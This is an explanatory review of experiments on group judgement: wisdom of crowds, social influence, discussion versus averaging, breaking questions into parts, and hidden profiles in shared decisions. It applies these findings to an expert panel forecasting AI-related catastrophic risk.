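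Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát use a simpler predictor, the share of members whose first answers are on the same side of the mean as the truth. The four experts who put the chance of a disaster at 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent had a mean of 14 percent. If the true figure is below 14 percent, three of the four are on the same side of the mean as the truth, so a dominant member chosen at random has a three in four chance of pulling the mean in the right direction, compared with one in four if the true figure is higher.

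In the experiment with 4,000 people, this share mattered most for the groups that talked by text chat. Their mean improved in 69 percent of trials when the majority was on the same side of it as the true answer, and in 40 percent when the majority was on the other side. The majority's position made little difference in groups that exchanged only numbers, probably because nobody can dominate a list of numbers the way they can dominate a conversation. An office that fears one extreme answer could also take the median of the first answers instead of relying on a dominant member to correct the mean.

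### Answering one after another

In the experiments described so far, everyone gave a first answer alone. In many meetings, the chair asks people in turn, so most of them hear several answers before giving their own. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt argue that seeing other people's answers can help after everyone has voted independently, but does harm if they haven't.

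In eight laboratory sessions, groups of about a dozen people answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which of two paintings was by van Gogh. Some groups answered independently. In the others, people answered in turn and could see the earlier votes. On the 25 questions that most people answering independently got right, the independent groups reached a correct majority in 179 of 200 cases and the sequential groups in 160. The independent groups did better in seven sessions and tied in the other.

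Individual votes nevertheless became more accurate on average when people could see earlier ones. If 15 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If they instead copy each other so much that every group is unanimous, and 70 percent of groups agree on the right answer, individual accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent but majority accuracy falls from about 79 to 70 percent. The majority does worse because everyone in a group now makes the same errors, so the errors no longer cancel out.

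Making a group larger does not necessarily protect it from early mistakes. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, describes an online experiment with groups of 100. Early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but if the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the mistaken majority lasted to the end. Early votes can also decide the outcome in Frey and van de Rijt's model. When 51 percent of people would get a question right alone, fairly strong copying leads a group to settle at about either 93 percent or 8 percent correct.

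The comparison partly reverses on questions that most people get wrong. In the groups of 100, 30 percent of sequential majorities were right on such questions, compared with 9 percent of independent ones. Online groups of 15 showed no such benefit, and Frey and van de Rijt had not designed the experiments to study these questions. An early correct vote may sometimes keep a group from adopting a common misconception, but a panel cannot know in advance whether most of its members hold one.

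### A panel that circulates its members' probabilities

The clearest lesson for the office is to collect everyone's probability privately before anyone sees another's, and to keep those first answers after the panel has revised them. The first answers show how much the specialists disagreed, and the revised ones will probably look more precise than they are. It may matter less whether the office sends out the full list or only the average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that both improved accuracy by similar amounts.

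The office should not expect the average to become much more accurate. In the equal networks of Becker, Brackbill and Centola, the mean's error fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in the seven trials that used percentages, and by less than 0.04 in the six that used counts and prices. The percentage result is somewhat encouraging because panelists who forecast probabilities also work on a scale that ends at 100 percent. But participants estimating the percentage of people wearing hats in a photograph could all see the photograph, and none of the percentage questions resembled a choice between a 0.1 and a 1 percent chance of disaster.

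We also don't know whether the best-informed specialists would revise the least. A machine-learning researcher might hold firm because of real knowledge, or because everyone in the same laboratory thinks alike. In a jar-guessing experiment described in National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, other people's guesses led the crowd astray, but showing people the best guess so far brought the median back to a reasonable figure. An expert panel couldn't use this method for forecasts about 2035, because nobody can identify the best forecast in time to circulate it.

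A number also leaves out the evidence behind it, so the three specialists could not move from 30 percent each to 50 on the basis of each other's numbers alone. Seeing three identical answers might even make them more confident in 30. If the biosecurity specialist answered 5 percent instead, the others would see the disagreement but would not learn that amateurs nearly always fail at a particular laboratory step. They could move towards 5 percent out of deference or ignore it as an outlier, but they could not judge which response was right.

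Disappointing results from exchanging numbers are therefore not evidence that discussion would fail. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), even language models estimating the number of disks in a jar improved slightly when they saw one another's answers and much more when they deliberated.

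## Experiments that compare discussion with averaging

To test whether talking works better than exchanging only numbers, researchers compare a group's answer after discussion with the average of its members' first answers. Older evidence gave little reason to prefer discussion. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites several reviews, including Hill's from 1982 and one by Gigone and Hastie from 1997, for the conclusion that a mean, a median or a majority vote does at least as well as more complex strategies. Researchers have since found conditions in which discussion clearly beats the average, and others in which it does serious harm.

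### Pairs who estimate before they talk

Minson, Mueller and Larrick studied people working in pairs. When a quantity could take a very wide range of values, partners who made separate estimates and then talked were more accurate than the average of those estimates, because talking helped them catch egregious errors. When the quantity had natural limits, they were only as accurate as the average. Talking without first making separate estimates greatly reduced accuracy on both kinds of question, because partners considered too narrow a range of answers.

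Suppose two people estimate the population of a city of one million. One writes 800,000 and the other, who has confused the city with its country, writes 30 million. Their mean is 15.4 million, but a short conversation would expose the mistake and leave them near 800,000. On a question about percentages, no estimate can be off by more than 100 points, so discussion has less error to correct. If the pair talk before writing down their own estimates and the confused partner speaks first, the other may start from 30 million and never adjust down to 800,000.

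Forecasts of the year in which AI will reach some ability have a wide range in this sense. Estimates of a small risk can also differ by a factor of several hundred, as with the four experts who answered between 0.1 and 50 percent. It is unclear whether discussion would improve these estimates as it improves estimates of populations, because an expert who answers 50 percent may not have made a mistake that the others can point out.

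### Four discussions against 1,400 people

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment from September 2015 with 5,180 people in the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who only recorded the answers, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. Only 280 groups handed in complete answers, so the main comparison involves 1,400 people.

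The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. However, one group's agreed answer was not detectably better than the average of five first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was not detectably better than the average of ten. For an office that plans to convene a single panel, the one-group result is more relevant than the 49 percent reduction.

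Navajas and colleagues found that the agreed answers were less biased than the averages of first answers, but that discussion made groups' answers differ more from one another. This could produce both results. Suppose, for example, that the average of five first answers tends to be 40 too low, with a standard deviation of 30 across groups, while agreed answers tend to be 25 too low, with a standard deviation of 45. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and averaging the answers of several independent groups divides the variance by the number of groups.

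| | One group | Four groups averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of first answers | 1,600 + 900 = 2,500 | 1,600 + 225 = 1,825 |
| Agreed answer | 625 + 2,025 = 2,650 | 625 + 506 = 1,131 |

A single conversation can push a group's estimate in an arbitrary direction, which adds about as much error as the lower bias removes. Averaging over several conversations removes most of that added error and keeps the lower bias. For the same reason, when Navajas and colleagues averaged people's revised answers, the error was 26 percent lower if each answer came from a different group than if the answers came from the same few groups. The average of five revised answers from five groups was more accurate than the average of every first answer in the auditorium.

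An office with fifteen panelists could therefore split them into three groups, have each group discuss separately, and average the results. Panelists would not have to reach a consensus within each group, since averages of revised individual answers were generally more accurate than averages of consensus answers, although this varied by question. But the benefit depends on the groups making different mistakes, which is less likely if all fifteen panelists have read the same reports.

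Answering a second time explains little of the improvement by itself. On the four questions that groups did not discuss, people's second answers lowered the crowd's error by less than 3 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because people also spent an extra minute on the questions they discussed.

Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had merely found a better way of averaging. They applied seven rules to the first answers, including taking the median, weighting by confidence and following the most confident member, and the groups' answers were more accurate than the results of all seven. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, takes this as a sign that groups can weigh information in a fairly sophisticated way even in one minute. In a follow-up, 100 students rated the ways they had reached agreement. Sharing arguments received an average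 rating of 7.7 out of 10, and averaging received at most 5. But following whoever sounded most confident received between 6 and 7, so the ratings do not establish how much the arguments contributed.

### Answers that a member can prove

Arguments should help most when someone who has the right answer can prove it to the others. Psychologists call this property of a question its demonstrability. In one puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried John, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people working alone say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married, but anyone who sees the answer can convince someone else in two sentences.

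Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, gave this puzzle and several other problems to 1,958 visitors at science festivals in 11 French towns. Each of the 33 groups had about 20 to 210 people, who sat in a grid and worked on one problem. Participants wrote an answer every minute, first for five minutes in silence and then for ten minutes while talking to the people around them.

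| Problem | After silence | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda | 12% right | 84% right |
| A baguette and a sweet cost €1.10 and the baguette costs €1 more; what does the sweet cost? (5 cents) | 41% right | 91% right |
| Lifts in the Empire State Building (73) | Average individual error 55 | Average individual error 48 |
| Goals at the 2010 World Cup (145) | Average individual error 96 | Average individual error 52 |

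On the two problems with provable answers, most members were right in 2 of 13 groups before the discussion and in all 13 after it. On the two factual questions, the error of the group's average fell in all six groups that estimated the number of lifts, but among the groups that estimated goals, it rose in two and fell in two.

The identity that links individual error, group error and diversity explains the difference. Guesses about the World Cup drew closer together without their mean getting closer to the truth, so individual error fell but group error did not. On the question about lifts, nearly everyone had guessed too low, and discussion raised the guesses of whole groups. Perhaps people could argue that such a tall building must need many lifts, even though nobody could prove it had 73.

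In nine of the ten groups with factual questions, participants moved further towards the truth than towards their group's earlier average. Mercier and Claidière conclude that arguments persuaded them, since people who were conforming would have moved towards the average. The experiment had no comparison group that stayed silent throughout. But in a similar earlier experiment on logical and mathematical problems, with groups of 11 to 25, performance improved faster when neighbours could talk than when they could only see each other's answers.

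Forecasts have very low demonstrability, since nobody can now prove what will happen by 2035. Some claims that support a forecast are more demonstrable. A panelist can show a colleague that a calculation contains a mistake, that a test measured something narrower than its name suggests, or that they have been defining "epidemic" differently.

### Breaking the question into parts

If parts of a question are easier to argue about than the whole, groups might benefit from dividing it up. The physicist Enrico Fermi made this method famous for rough calculations, dividing a quantity into simpler components, guessing each one, and combining the guesses. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this method explains the success of small groups.

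One group in their research estimated the number of steps inside the Obelisk, a monument in Buenos Aires. A member suggested that it was about 70 metres tall, and another compared it to a 20-floor building. At 10 steps per floor, that made 200. Someone objected that a floor has more like 15 steps, which made 300. The group thought this was too high and settled on 250.

The true number is 206, so the objection made the estimate worse. A second group discussed the same question by sharing their first guesses, which ranged from 75 to 400, and also settled on 250. The two chats illustrate the methods but don't show that either is better. They do show that members can correct a component of an estimate, such as the steps per floor, when they couldn't say anything useful about a bare guess of 200.

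In Study 1, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put 500 people into 125 groups of four and gave each group up to five minutes to discuss each question by text chat. They measured error in units of the typical distance between a first answer and the median first answer. The average of a group's first answers had a mean error of 1.18, compared with 0.72 for the group's agreed answer. Single groups did beat their own averages here, perhaps because they had up to five minutes per question, while the Buenos Aires audience had one. Discarding absurd guesses can't fully explain the improvement, because the analysis had already excluded extreme answers.

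Ten trained raters then scored each chat on how much the group had exchanged numbers and broken the question down. Groups that did more breaking down had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.20), and groups that exchanged numbers more had larger ones (0.16). These correlations are weak, but the groups that broke questions down had not been more accurate before they talked, and groups with longer chats were not detectably more accurate. Each member also wrote close to a quarter of the messages, regardless of their accuracy or confidence, which suggests that the gains did not come from one dominant person. But the share of messages is only a rough guide to influence, and Silver, Mellers and Tetlock examined influence more directly in face-to-face groups.

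In Study 2, a short video told 30 groups of four to break each question down and another 30 to share their first estimates and combine them. The groups told to break questions down had errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller, and their agreed answers beat 73 percent of their members' first answers, compared with 63 percent in the other groups. This is only weak evidence of cause and effect, because a statistical test only just favoured breaking questions down (p = 0.039) and the confidence interval for the size of the difference included zero. The study also had no groups that talked without instructions, so part of the difference could be because telling people to share estimates made their answers worse.

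In Study 3, all 160 participants were told to break the questions down, half of them in groups of four and half alone. Those who worked in groups ended with individual errors that were 0.24 smaller on the same scale. They also wrote more corrections, such as remarks that a figure was too high, and people whose chats contained more corrections tended to be more accurate afterwards. But the tests compared individuals, so they don't show whether four people who talk do better than the averaged estimates of four people who each break the question down alone.

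The office could ask its three specialists to take its own question apart in this way. Suppose they expect 20 serious attempts to start an epidemic with the help of AI by 2035. They give each attempt a 5 percent chance of producing a usable organism, and each usable organism a 10 percent chance of causing an epidemic. Each attempt then has a 0.5 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

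1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

The biosecurity specialist, who knows the laboratory step at which amateurs usually fail, might object that 5 percent should be 1 percent. That lowers the total to about 2 percent, and the other two can see which figure changed and ask why. But errors in the same direction multiply. If all three original figures are twice too high, the true chance is about 1.2 percent and the panel's estimate is nearly eight times too high. A breakdown that leaves out one of the ways an epidemic could start would make the total too low.

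### When the panel has to answer yes or no

Offices often need a decision as well as a number, for example whether a risk exceeds the threshold for applying a new rule. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that social influence can worsen a group's vote on such a question even while improving the group's average estimate.

In their experiment, groups of 20 answered questions such as whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. Participants saw how the others had voted and could then change their own votes. The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 trials that began with a correct majority and fell by an average of 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong majority. One trial began with an even split. In one group, the share voting for the wrong answer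 rose from 53 to 74 percent.

People who were right changed their votes less often than people who were wrong (13 percent versus 21 percent). With numerical estimates, a difference like this is enough to improve the group's average. In a vote, it is not enough to correct a wrong majority, because people in the minority see that most others disagree with them, while people in the majority have little reason to reconsider.

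Exchanging numbers before voting does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of the earlier network experiments, a group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Its mean improved from 435 to 466 after people saw each other's estimates. But if asked whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, the share wrongly answering yes would have risen from 74 to 84 percent. Some people who had correctly guessed more than 600 moved down towards the others, to below 600, while most low guessers who moved up were still below it.

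Becker, Guilbeault and Smith show that when estimates converge, the initial majority grows unless the threshold lies between the group's original median and its final mean. They tested this rule on the data from Zurich, Pennsylvania and the network experiment by working out how each participant would have voted at many thresholds. The rule correctly predicted between 76 and 84 percent of the outcomes.

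These results seem to conflict with those from the French festivals, where discussion overturned wrong majorities in 11 of 13 groups. But the festival problems had provable answers, and participants could explain the proofs. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith accept that a convincing argument can let a minority prevail, but they expect this to be the exception. They are probably right about AI forecasts, since a dissenter can rarely prove that a forecast is correct.

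They advise groups to discuss the underlying number rather than the yes-or-no question, then compare the final average with the threshold. If the office wanted to know whether the risk of an epidemic exceeds 5 percent, it would ask the panel for probabilities and make the comparison itself. Where the rules require a vote, members should vote independently. If they have to meet first, they could share facts and keep their conclusions to themselves.

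### From trivia to forecasts

Nearly all these experiments used questions with known answers. According to a commentary from Delaware Public Media, both of Navajas and colleagues' studies dealt only with trivia or general knowledge, so many questions remain. In *Democratic forecast* (2022), however, Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues asked untrained members of the public to predict future events, first alone and then in small groups that had to agree. Deliberation made individual predictions significantly more accurate, and averaging the agreed predictions of as few as two groups gave better results than averaging 100 individual ones.

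So discussion can help even when nobody in the room remembers the answer. That is encouraging for panels, but the participants were lay people, who may have had more to learn from one another than specialists who have followed a subject for years. The comparison with 100 separate people also does not measure how much discussion would improve a single panel's estimate over the average of its own members' estimates.

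First answers in the laboratory are also usually hasty. Navajas and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for each, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues allowed five minutes for all eight questions. Many people would have improved such answers by thinking a little longer. A forecast that specialists have spent a week on is harder to improve, and a few minutes of discussion may not be enough. But specialists have more evidence to exchange than strangers guessing the height of a tower, and an office can give them an afternoon to discuss it.

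Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to questions where people can easily judge whether an answer is correct and nobody has a reason to vote strategically. A panelist on AI, by contrast, may have an employer, a research budget or a published prediction to defend, and no one on the panel can check the answer.

Navajas and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that people should pool numbers when they predict and exchange reasons when they solve problems. By that standard, a forecasting panel should mostly average, but once it has broken a forecast into parts, some of those parts are problems to solve by discussion. The specialists can settle by argument how often amateurs have failed at the laboratory step so far. But they can only predict how often amateurs will fail with the help of AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the office may do better to average their separate answers to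 that question.

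## Experiments in which each member holds different facts

Averaging separate answers cannot solve a hidden profile, because each member's own facts point to the wrong option. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives a small example in which option A has six merits and three faults, while B has three merits and six faults. A is clearly better if all the facts count equally. But three judges have to choose, and each knows only some of the facts, which are numbered here.

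| | Merits of A | Faults of A | Merits of B | Faults of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 knows | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | B |
| Judge 2 knows | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 | B |
| Judge 3 knows | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6 | B |
| Together they know | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 6 | A |

Every judge knows all of A's faults and all of B's merits, but only two of A's merits and two of B's faults. It is sensible for each judge to prefer B, given what they have seen.

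### Why averaging fails here

Suppose each judge scores an option by subtracting its faults from its merits. All three give A −1 and B +1, so the mean, the median and a unanimous vote all favour B. Someone who knew all the facts would give A +3 and B −3. No formula could recover this from the judges' scores, because they would give the same scores if A really were slightly worse than B.

Voting independently does not protect the group here, although Frey and van de Rijt's experiments showed that it protects a group from copying early mistakes. The judges have not influenced one another, yet they make the same mistake because they all know the same six facts in B's favour (A's three faults and B's three merits). Adding up their scores counts each of those six facts three times and each of the twelve facts in A's favour once. B therefore wins by 18 to 12, although the facts favour A by 12 to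 6.

A larger panel can be even worse. If twelve judges each know the six shared facts and one of the other twelve facts, every judge favours B by five points instead of two.

Somebody has to put the facts together to find the right answer. The judges could do this by talking, or the office could collect their facts in writing and combine them. The three specialists who each answered 30 percent when their combined facts supported 50 had a milder version of this problem. Their average was too low, but each specialist's private fact had moved the estimate in the right direction.

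### How often groups find the answer

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) began this line of research. Students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose a student body president from three fictional candidates. The best candidate had eight merits and four faults, and the other two each had four merits and four faults. The rest of the information about the candidates was neutral.

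In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the others, each member read about all four of the best candidate's faults but only two of his merits. In some of these groups, every member's sheet favoured the same rival. In the rest, two sheets favoured one rival and two favoured the other. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that their colleagues might have different information. The students handed back their sheets before the discussion, so they had to rely on memory.

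| What members had read | Members who preferred the best candidate before discussion | Members who preferred him afterwards | Groups that chose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Sheets that favoured one rival | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Sheets split between two rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% |

The members of every group had all the facts between them, but when their individual sheets were incomplete, only 18 percent of groups chose the best candidate. Disagreement between supporters of the two rivals did not bring out more facts, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to. All seven groups that succeeded with incomplete sheets happened to start with at least two members who preferred the best candidate.

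Before and after the discussion, the students also wrote down what they remembered. In the groups with incomplete sheets, they recalled more of the winner's merits afterwards, most of which they had already read about. They did not recall a significantly larger share of the winner's faults, which their colleagues could have told them about.

Later experiments usually had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to succeed than groups in which every member had all the facts.

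*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covered 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including some working teams. Groups that shared more information performed better (a correlation of 0.42), and the link was stronger for facts that only one member had known (0.50). But groups facing hidden profiles spent far more time on shared facts. The correlation between how widely members knew a fact and how much time it received was 0.69, where zero would mean equal time. It rose to 0.86 on questions without a provable answer, a category that includes forecasts about AI, though only four studies had used such questions.

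Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups shared more when their members were similar, and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. So the groups with the most to gain from sharing facts shared the least. A panel whose members come from different fields may therefore share less of what its members know.

### Too little pooling or biased pooling

Stasser and Titus attribute the neglect of unshared facts partly to chance, which can produce it even when nobody is stubborn or secretive. If each of three judges has a 20 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a fact known to only one comes up 20 percent of the time.

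The imbalance in how often shared and unshared facts come up may not itself do the damage. Judge 1 in the example favours B by two points. The other two judges know eight facts in A's favour that Judge 1 lacks, and each one Judge 1 learns shifts the balance by a point, so any three are enough to make A the better option. Hearing about A's faults again shouldn't change anything, because Judge 1 has already counted them. If each unshared fact has a 20 percent chance of being mentioned, Judge 1 hears 1.6 of the eight on average, which is too few. At 40 percent the average is 3.2, which is enough, even though shared facts still come up nearly twice as often.

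Several findings suggest that the number of unshared facts a group discusses matters more than the share of the discussion they take up. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that, in a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, good decisions were much more strongly associated with bringing up more of the unshared facts (0.56) than with devoting a larger share of the discussion to them (0.25).

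Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, reached the same conclusion by comparing real groups with two standards. The groups made better choices than their members had made on average before discussion, but did worse than people did when nothing about the group could hinder them. They attribute the shortfall to members pooling too little information, not to a preference for shared facts. Discussion can therefore help with a hidden profile even though most groups fail to solve it, because a low success rate may still be better than that of the members' first choices.

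A chair who accepts this conclusion would worry less about time spent on familiar facts and more about ending the meeting before members mention the unfamiliar ones.

### Why hearing the facts may not be enough

Even people who hear every fact often keep their first preference. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that hidden profiles sometimes went unsolved even after they removed every obstacle that came from the group. Nicholson and colleagues describe 2010 work in which Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would fail solely because members kept their first preferences, even if they exchanged every fact. People give more weight to facts that fit what they already think. An economist who arrives with a firm estimate may therefore listen to the biosecurity specialist's whole explanation and still discount it.

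People also reward colleagues who agree with them. In experiments published by Mojzisch and colleagues in 2014, each participant exchanged information with a fictitious partner, which let the experimenters control what the participant heard. Participants thought more highly of partners who mentioned facts that supported the participant's preference, and such praise led people to mention more facts of that kind.

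Facts that everyone knows may also seem more trustworthy, because each listener can confirm them from memory, whereas an unshared fact depends on one person's word. Unshared facts can also be awkward to discuss. When Nicholson and colleagues recorded student groups, some members pretended to recognise information that was missing from their own sheets. In one discussion, the group largely ignored unshared facts even when someone repeated them.

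Repetition has an effect of its own, which Fiedler and colleagues isolated by testing people individually. In their first experiment, 84 people listened to a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Everyone heard all the facts, so they had nothing to pool and no earlier preference to defend. The recording repeated some facts in slightly different words. One applicant had three merits and three faults, and the recording mentioned the merits seven times in total. A better applicant had four merits and two faults, and the recording mentioned the faults six times in total.

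| Average rating out of 100 | Applicant with 3 merits, 3 faults | Applicant with 4 merits, 2 faults |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 46 | 59 |
| Merits of the first and faults of the second repeated | 56 | 49 |
| The same, with a warning to ignore repetition | 60 | 52 |

Repetition reversed the ranking, and the warning did not restore it. Different voices had repeated the facts, so listeners might have taken repetition as a sign that several flatmates agreed. But the bias persisted in a second experiment even when the same speaker repeated a fact, which gave listeners no further confirmation of it. Fiedler and colleagues think each hearing adds to an impression and that people cannot undo the effect by deciding to.

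This suggests that the amount of pooling is not the only concern. Judge 1 should not count A's faults again each time somebody mentions them, but real judges apparently do. Listening to a recording is more passive than a discussion, where someone can object that the group has already covered a point. Still, a written list that states each fact once would remove the problem more reliably than asking panelists to ignore repetition.

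### Experienced decision-makers

Most of these experiments used students, who may have cared little about a fictional candidate and had no practice in making decisions together. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) tested 141 paid, professionally trained board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose a manager from three candidates. The best candidate had seven merits and three faults, but each member's sheet listed all three faults and only three of the merits. In a preliminary test, all eight board members who saw the complete profiles chose this candidate.

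Eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19 percent) chose the best candidate, about the same proportion as among Stasser and Titus's students. In 35 groups, at least two members started with the same preference, and 29 of those groups adopted it. The other seven groups began with three different preferences, so one member in each already favoured the best candidate, but none of these groups chose that candidate. Groups were generally confident in their decisions, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

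Larson and colleagues found in 1996 that medical teams also discussed shared facts more readily than unshared ones. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch say this tendency matters particularly for groups such as medical and emergency teams, because specialists with different training have to combine what they know.

The success rate varies considerably between tasks. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, asked groups of three to six people to choose a new member of a university faculty, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly. These participants could write notes to use in the discussion, whereas the Dutch board members had to memorise their sheets in ten minutes. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the higher success rate to the notes. But the board members' result probably understates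 how well specialists can do with their papers in front of them and an afternoon to talk.

### What has helped

The simplest remedy is to keep people from announcing their preferences before they have exchanged facts. Nicholson and colleagues report that Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2010. Among participants who learned the preferences of fictitious other members, 28 percent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 percent of those who learned nothing about preferences. Knowing the preferences hurt performance even when one of them was for the right option. Among face-to-face groups, 40 percent succeeded when they discussed the candidates' attributes first, compared with 7 percent when they began with preferences.

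Groups left to themselves tend to start with someone asking each member for their choice, which is harmful. This happened in 14 of the 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues analysed closely.

An office can follow both this advice and the advice to collect everyone's probability before a discussion, although the two seem to conflict. The specialists could send their first estimates privately, and the office could withhold them until the panel has gone through the facts. Writing down a number might still make a specialist more attached to it, a drawback the office would have to accept to get a baseline.

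Making it clear who knows what also improved both the exchange of facts and the decisions in a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum that Nicholson and colleagues list. A member who knows which colleague is the group's expert on a candidate has a reason to ask that colleague for more and to believe the answer. Panels on AI already have part of this advantage, since everyone knows who the biosecurity specialist is. But the others may not know what to ask, so a chair could assign each specialist a topic in advance and ask for everything relevant to it.

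The evidence on dissent is mixed. Brodbeck and colleagues found in 2002 that groups with a dissenting minority exchanged more information and made better decisions. Yet disagreement did not help Stasser and Titus's groups or the Dutch boards that began with three different preferences. When members disagree over two wrong options, neither side has much reason to mention the merits of the right one. Even a member who favours the right option may be unable to explain why the others should favour it too.

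Assigning people to argue for a position has worked less well than real dissent. In a 2006 experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, each of three members argued for a different candidate. The groups mentioned more unshared facts but made no better decisions. Coffeng and colleagues gave some of the Dutch groups the same kind of roles and others a sheet for rating every candidate on ten competencies. Of the groups using either procedure, 14 percent chose the best candidate, compared with 24 percent of those using neither. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the procedures helped. The groups using a procedure talked longer and felt they had weighed the candidates' merits and faults better.

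Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, had more success with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group's favoured option. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues caution that the benefit may be smaller when the facts hide the right option more thoroughly, and Coffeng and colleagues describe it as a small effect in a subset of 25 groups.

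Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their chosen candidate had failed within a year and to explain why. In the first of their two studies, the number of groups choosing the best candidate fell from 31 to 24 after the exercise, because 18 of the 31 that had been right switched away and only 11 of the 25 that had been wrong switched to the best candidate. They still conclude from the two studies that the exercise helps. Imagining failure seems to make people doubt their choice, right or wrong, which is useful only if the choice was wrong.

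The contrast between these remedies fits what is known about the causes. Roles and rating sheets can bring out more facts, but by then people may already have a preference that affects how they judge those facts. Delaying preferences acts earlier and requires only some patience.

### How common hidden profiles are

Experimenters build these tasks to make groups fail. Stasser and Titus chose which facts to withhold from each member, and they point out that many other ways of dividing the facts are harmless. If each member receives a fair sample, everyone prefers the best option from the start and a vote will select it.

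Reimer and Hoffrage (2003), in *Information Aggregation in Groups*, simulated a committee of four choosing among three candidates, with 20 clues about each candidate's true quality distributed among the members at random. The members counted each candidate's merits and faults, then voted without discussion. In the setting with the most reliable clues, the committee chose correctly 89 percent of the time when every member had all the clues, and 82 percent when each had only a separate quarter of them. In three other settings, the loss was only three or four percentage points. Hidden profiles severe enough to make a committee choose wrongly must therefore be uncommon when facts are distributed at random.

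Arithmetic also limits when they can occur. If no two judges know the same fact, their scores add up to the score that someone with all the facts would give. Three judges who all favour B then cannot be wrong, because their three negative scores cannot add up to a positive one. A majority can still be wrong if one judge has very strong evidence for A and two have weak evidence for B. But for everyone to be misled, as in the table, some facts must be shared.

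This reassurance assumes that each fact counts independently of the others. *Modelling the prevalence of hidden profiles with complex argument structures* examines argument structures in which the meaning of some facts depends on other facts, and finds that many of these structures produce hidden profiles even when members have no information in common. Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of the centrist candidate has such a structure.

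In practice, facts are not distributed at random among members either. In another of Reimer and Hoffrage's simulations, each member received extra clues until they knew half of all the clues. In one setting, committees were right 69 percent of the time if the extra clues came from the ten most reliable, but 48 percent if they came from the ten least reliable. A panel is in a similar position if everybody has read about the same striking demonstration but only members from one field know the reasons for doubting it.

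Reimer and Hoffrage also question how these experiments define the right answer. Experimenters usually define the best option as the one with the most merits and fewest faults, so ignoring a fact can never improve a decision. In the simulations, the clues only partly predicted each candidate's true quality. When a few clues were much more reliable than the rest, committees whose members relied on the most reliable clue that separated the candidates were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for committees whose members counted every clue. A panel may therefore do better by concentrating on a few decisive facts than by considering every fact it can list.

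In the simulations in *Can simple group heuristics detect hidden profiles in randomly generated environments (2005)*, the groups that did best overall pooled what they knew while comparing the options on one kind of fact at a time. Simulated members report facts accurately and don't defend their first choice out of pride, so the result suggests how a panel might order its agenda but is not evidence that real panels would benefit.

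An office can look for a hidden profile before deciding whether to hold a meeting. It could ask each specialist for an estimate and the facts behind it, then mark the facts that only one person listed. The average may be adequate if some of these facts support a higher estimate and others a lower one. But if most support moving the average in the same direction, the office has good reason to bring the specialists together, or at least to send everyone the combined list and ask for new estimates.

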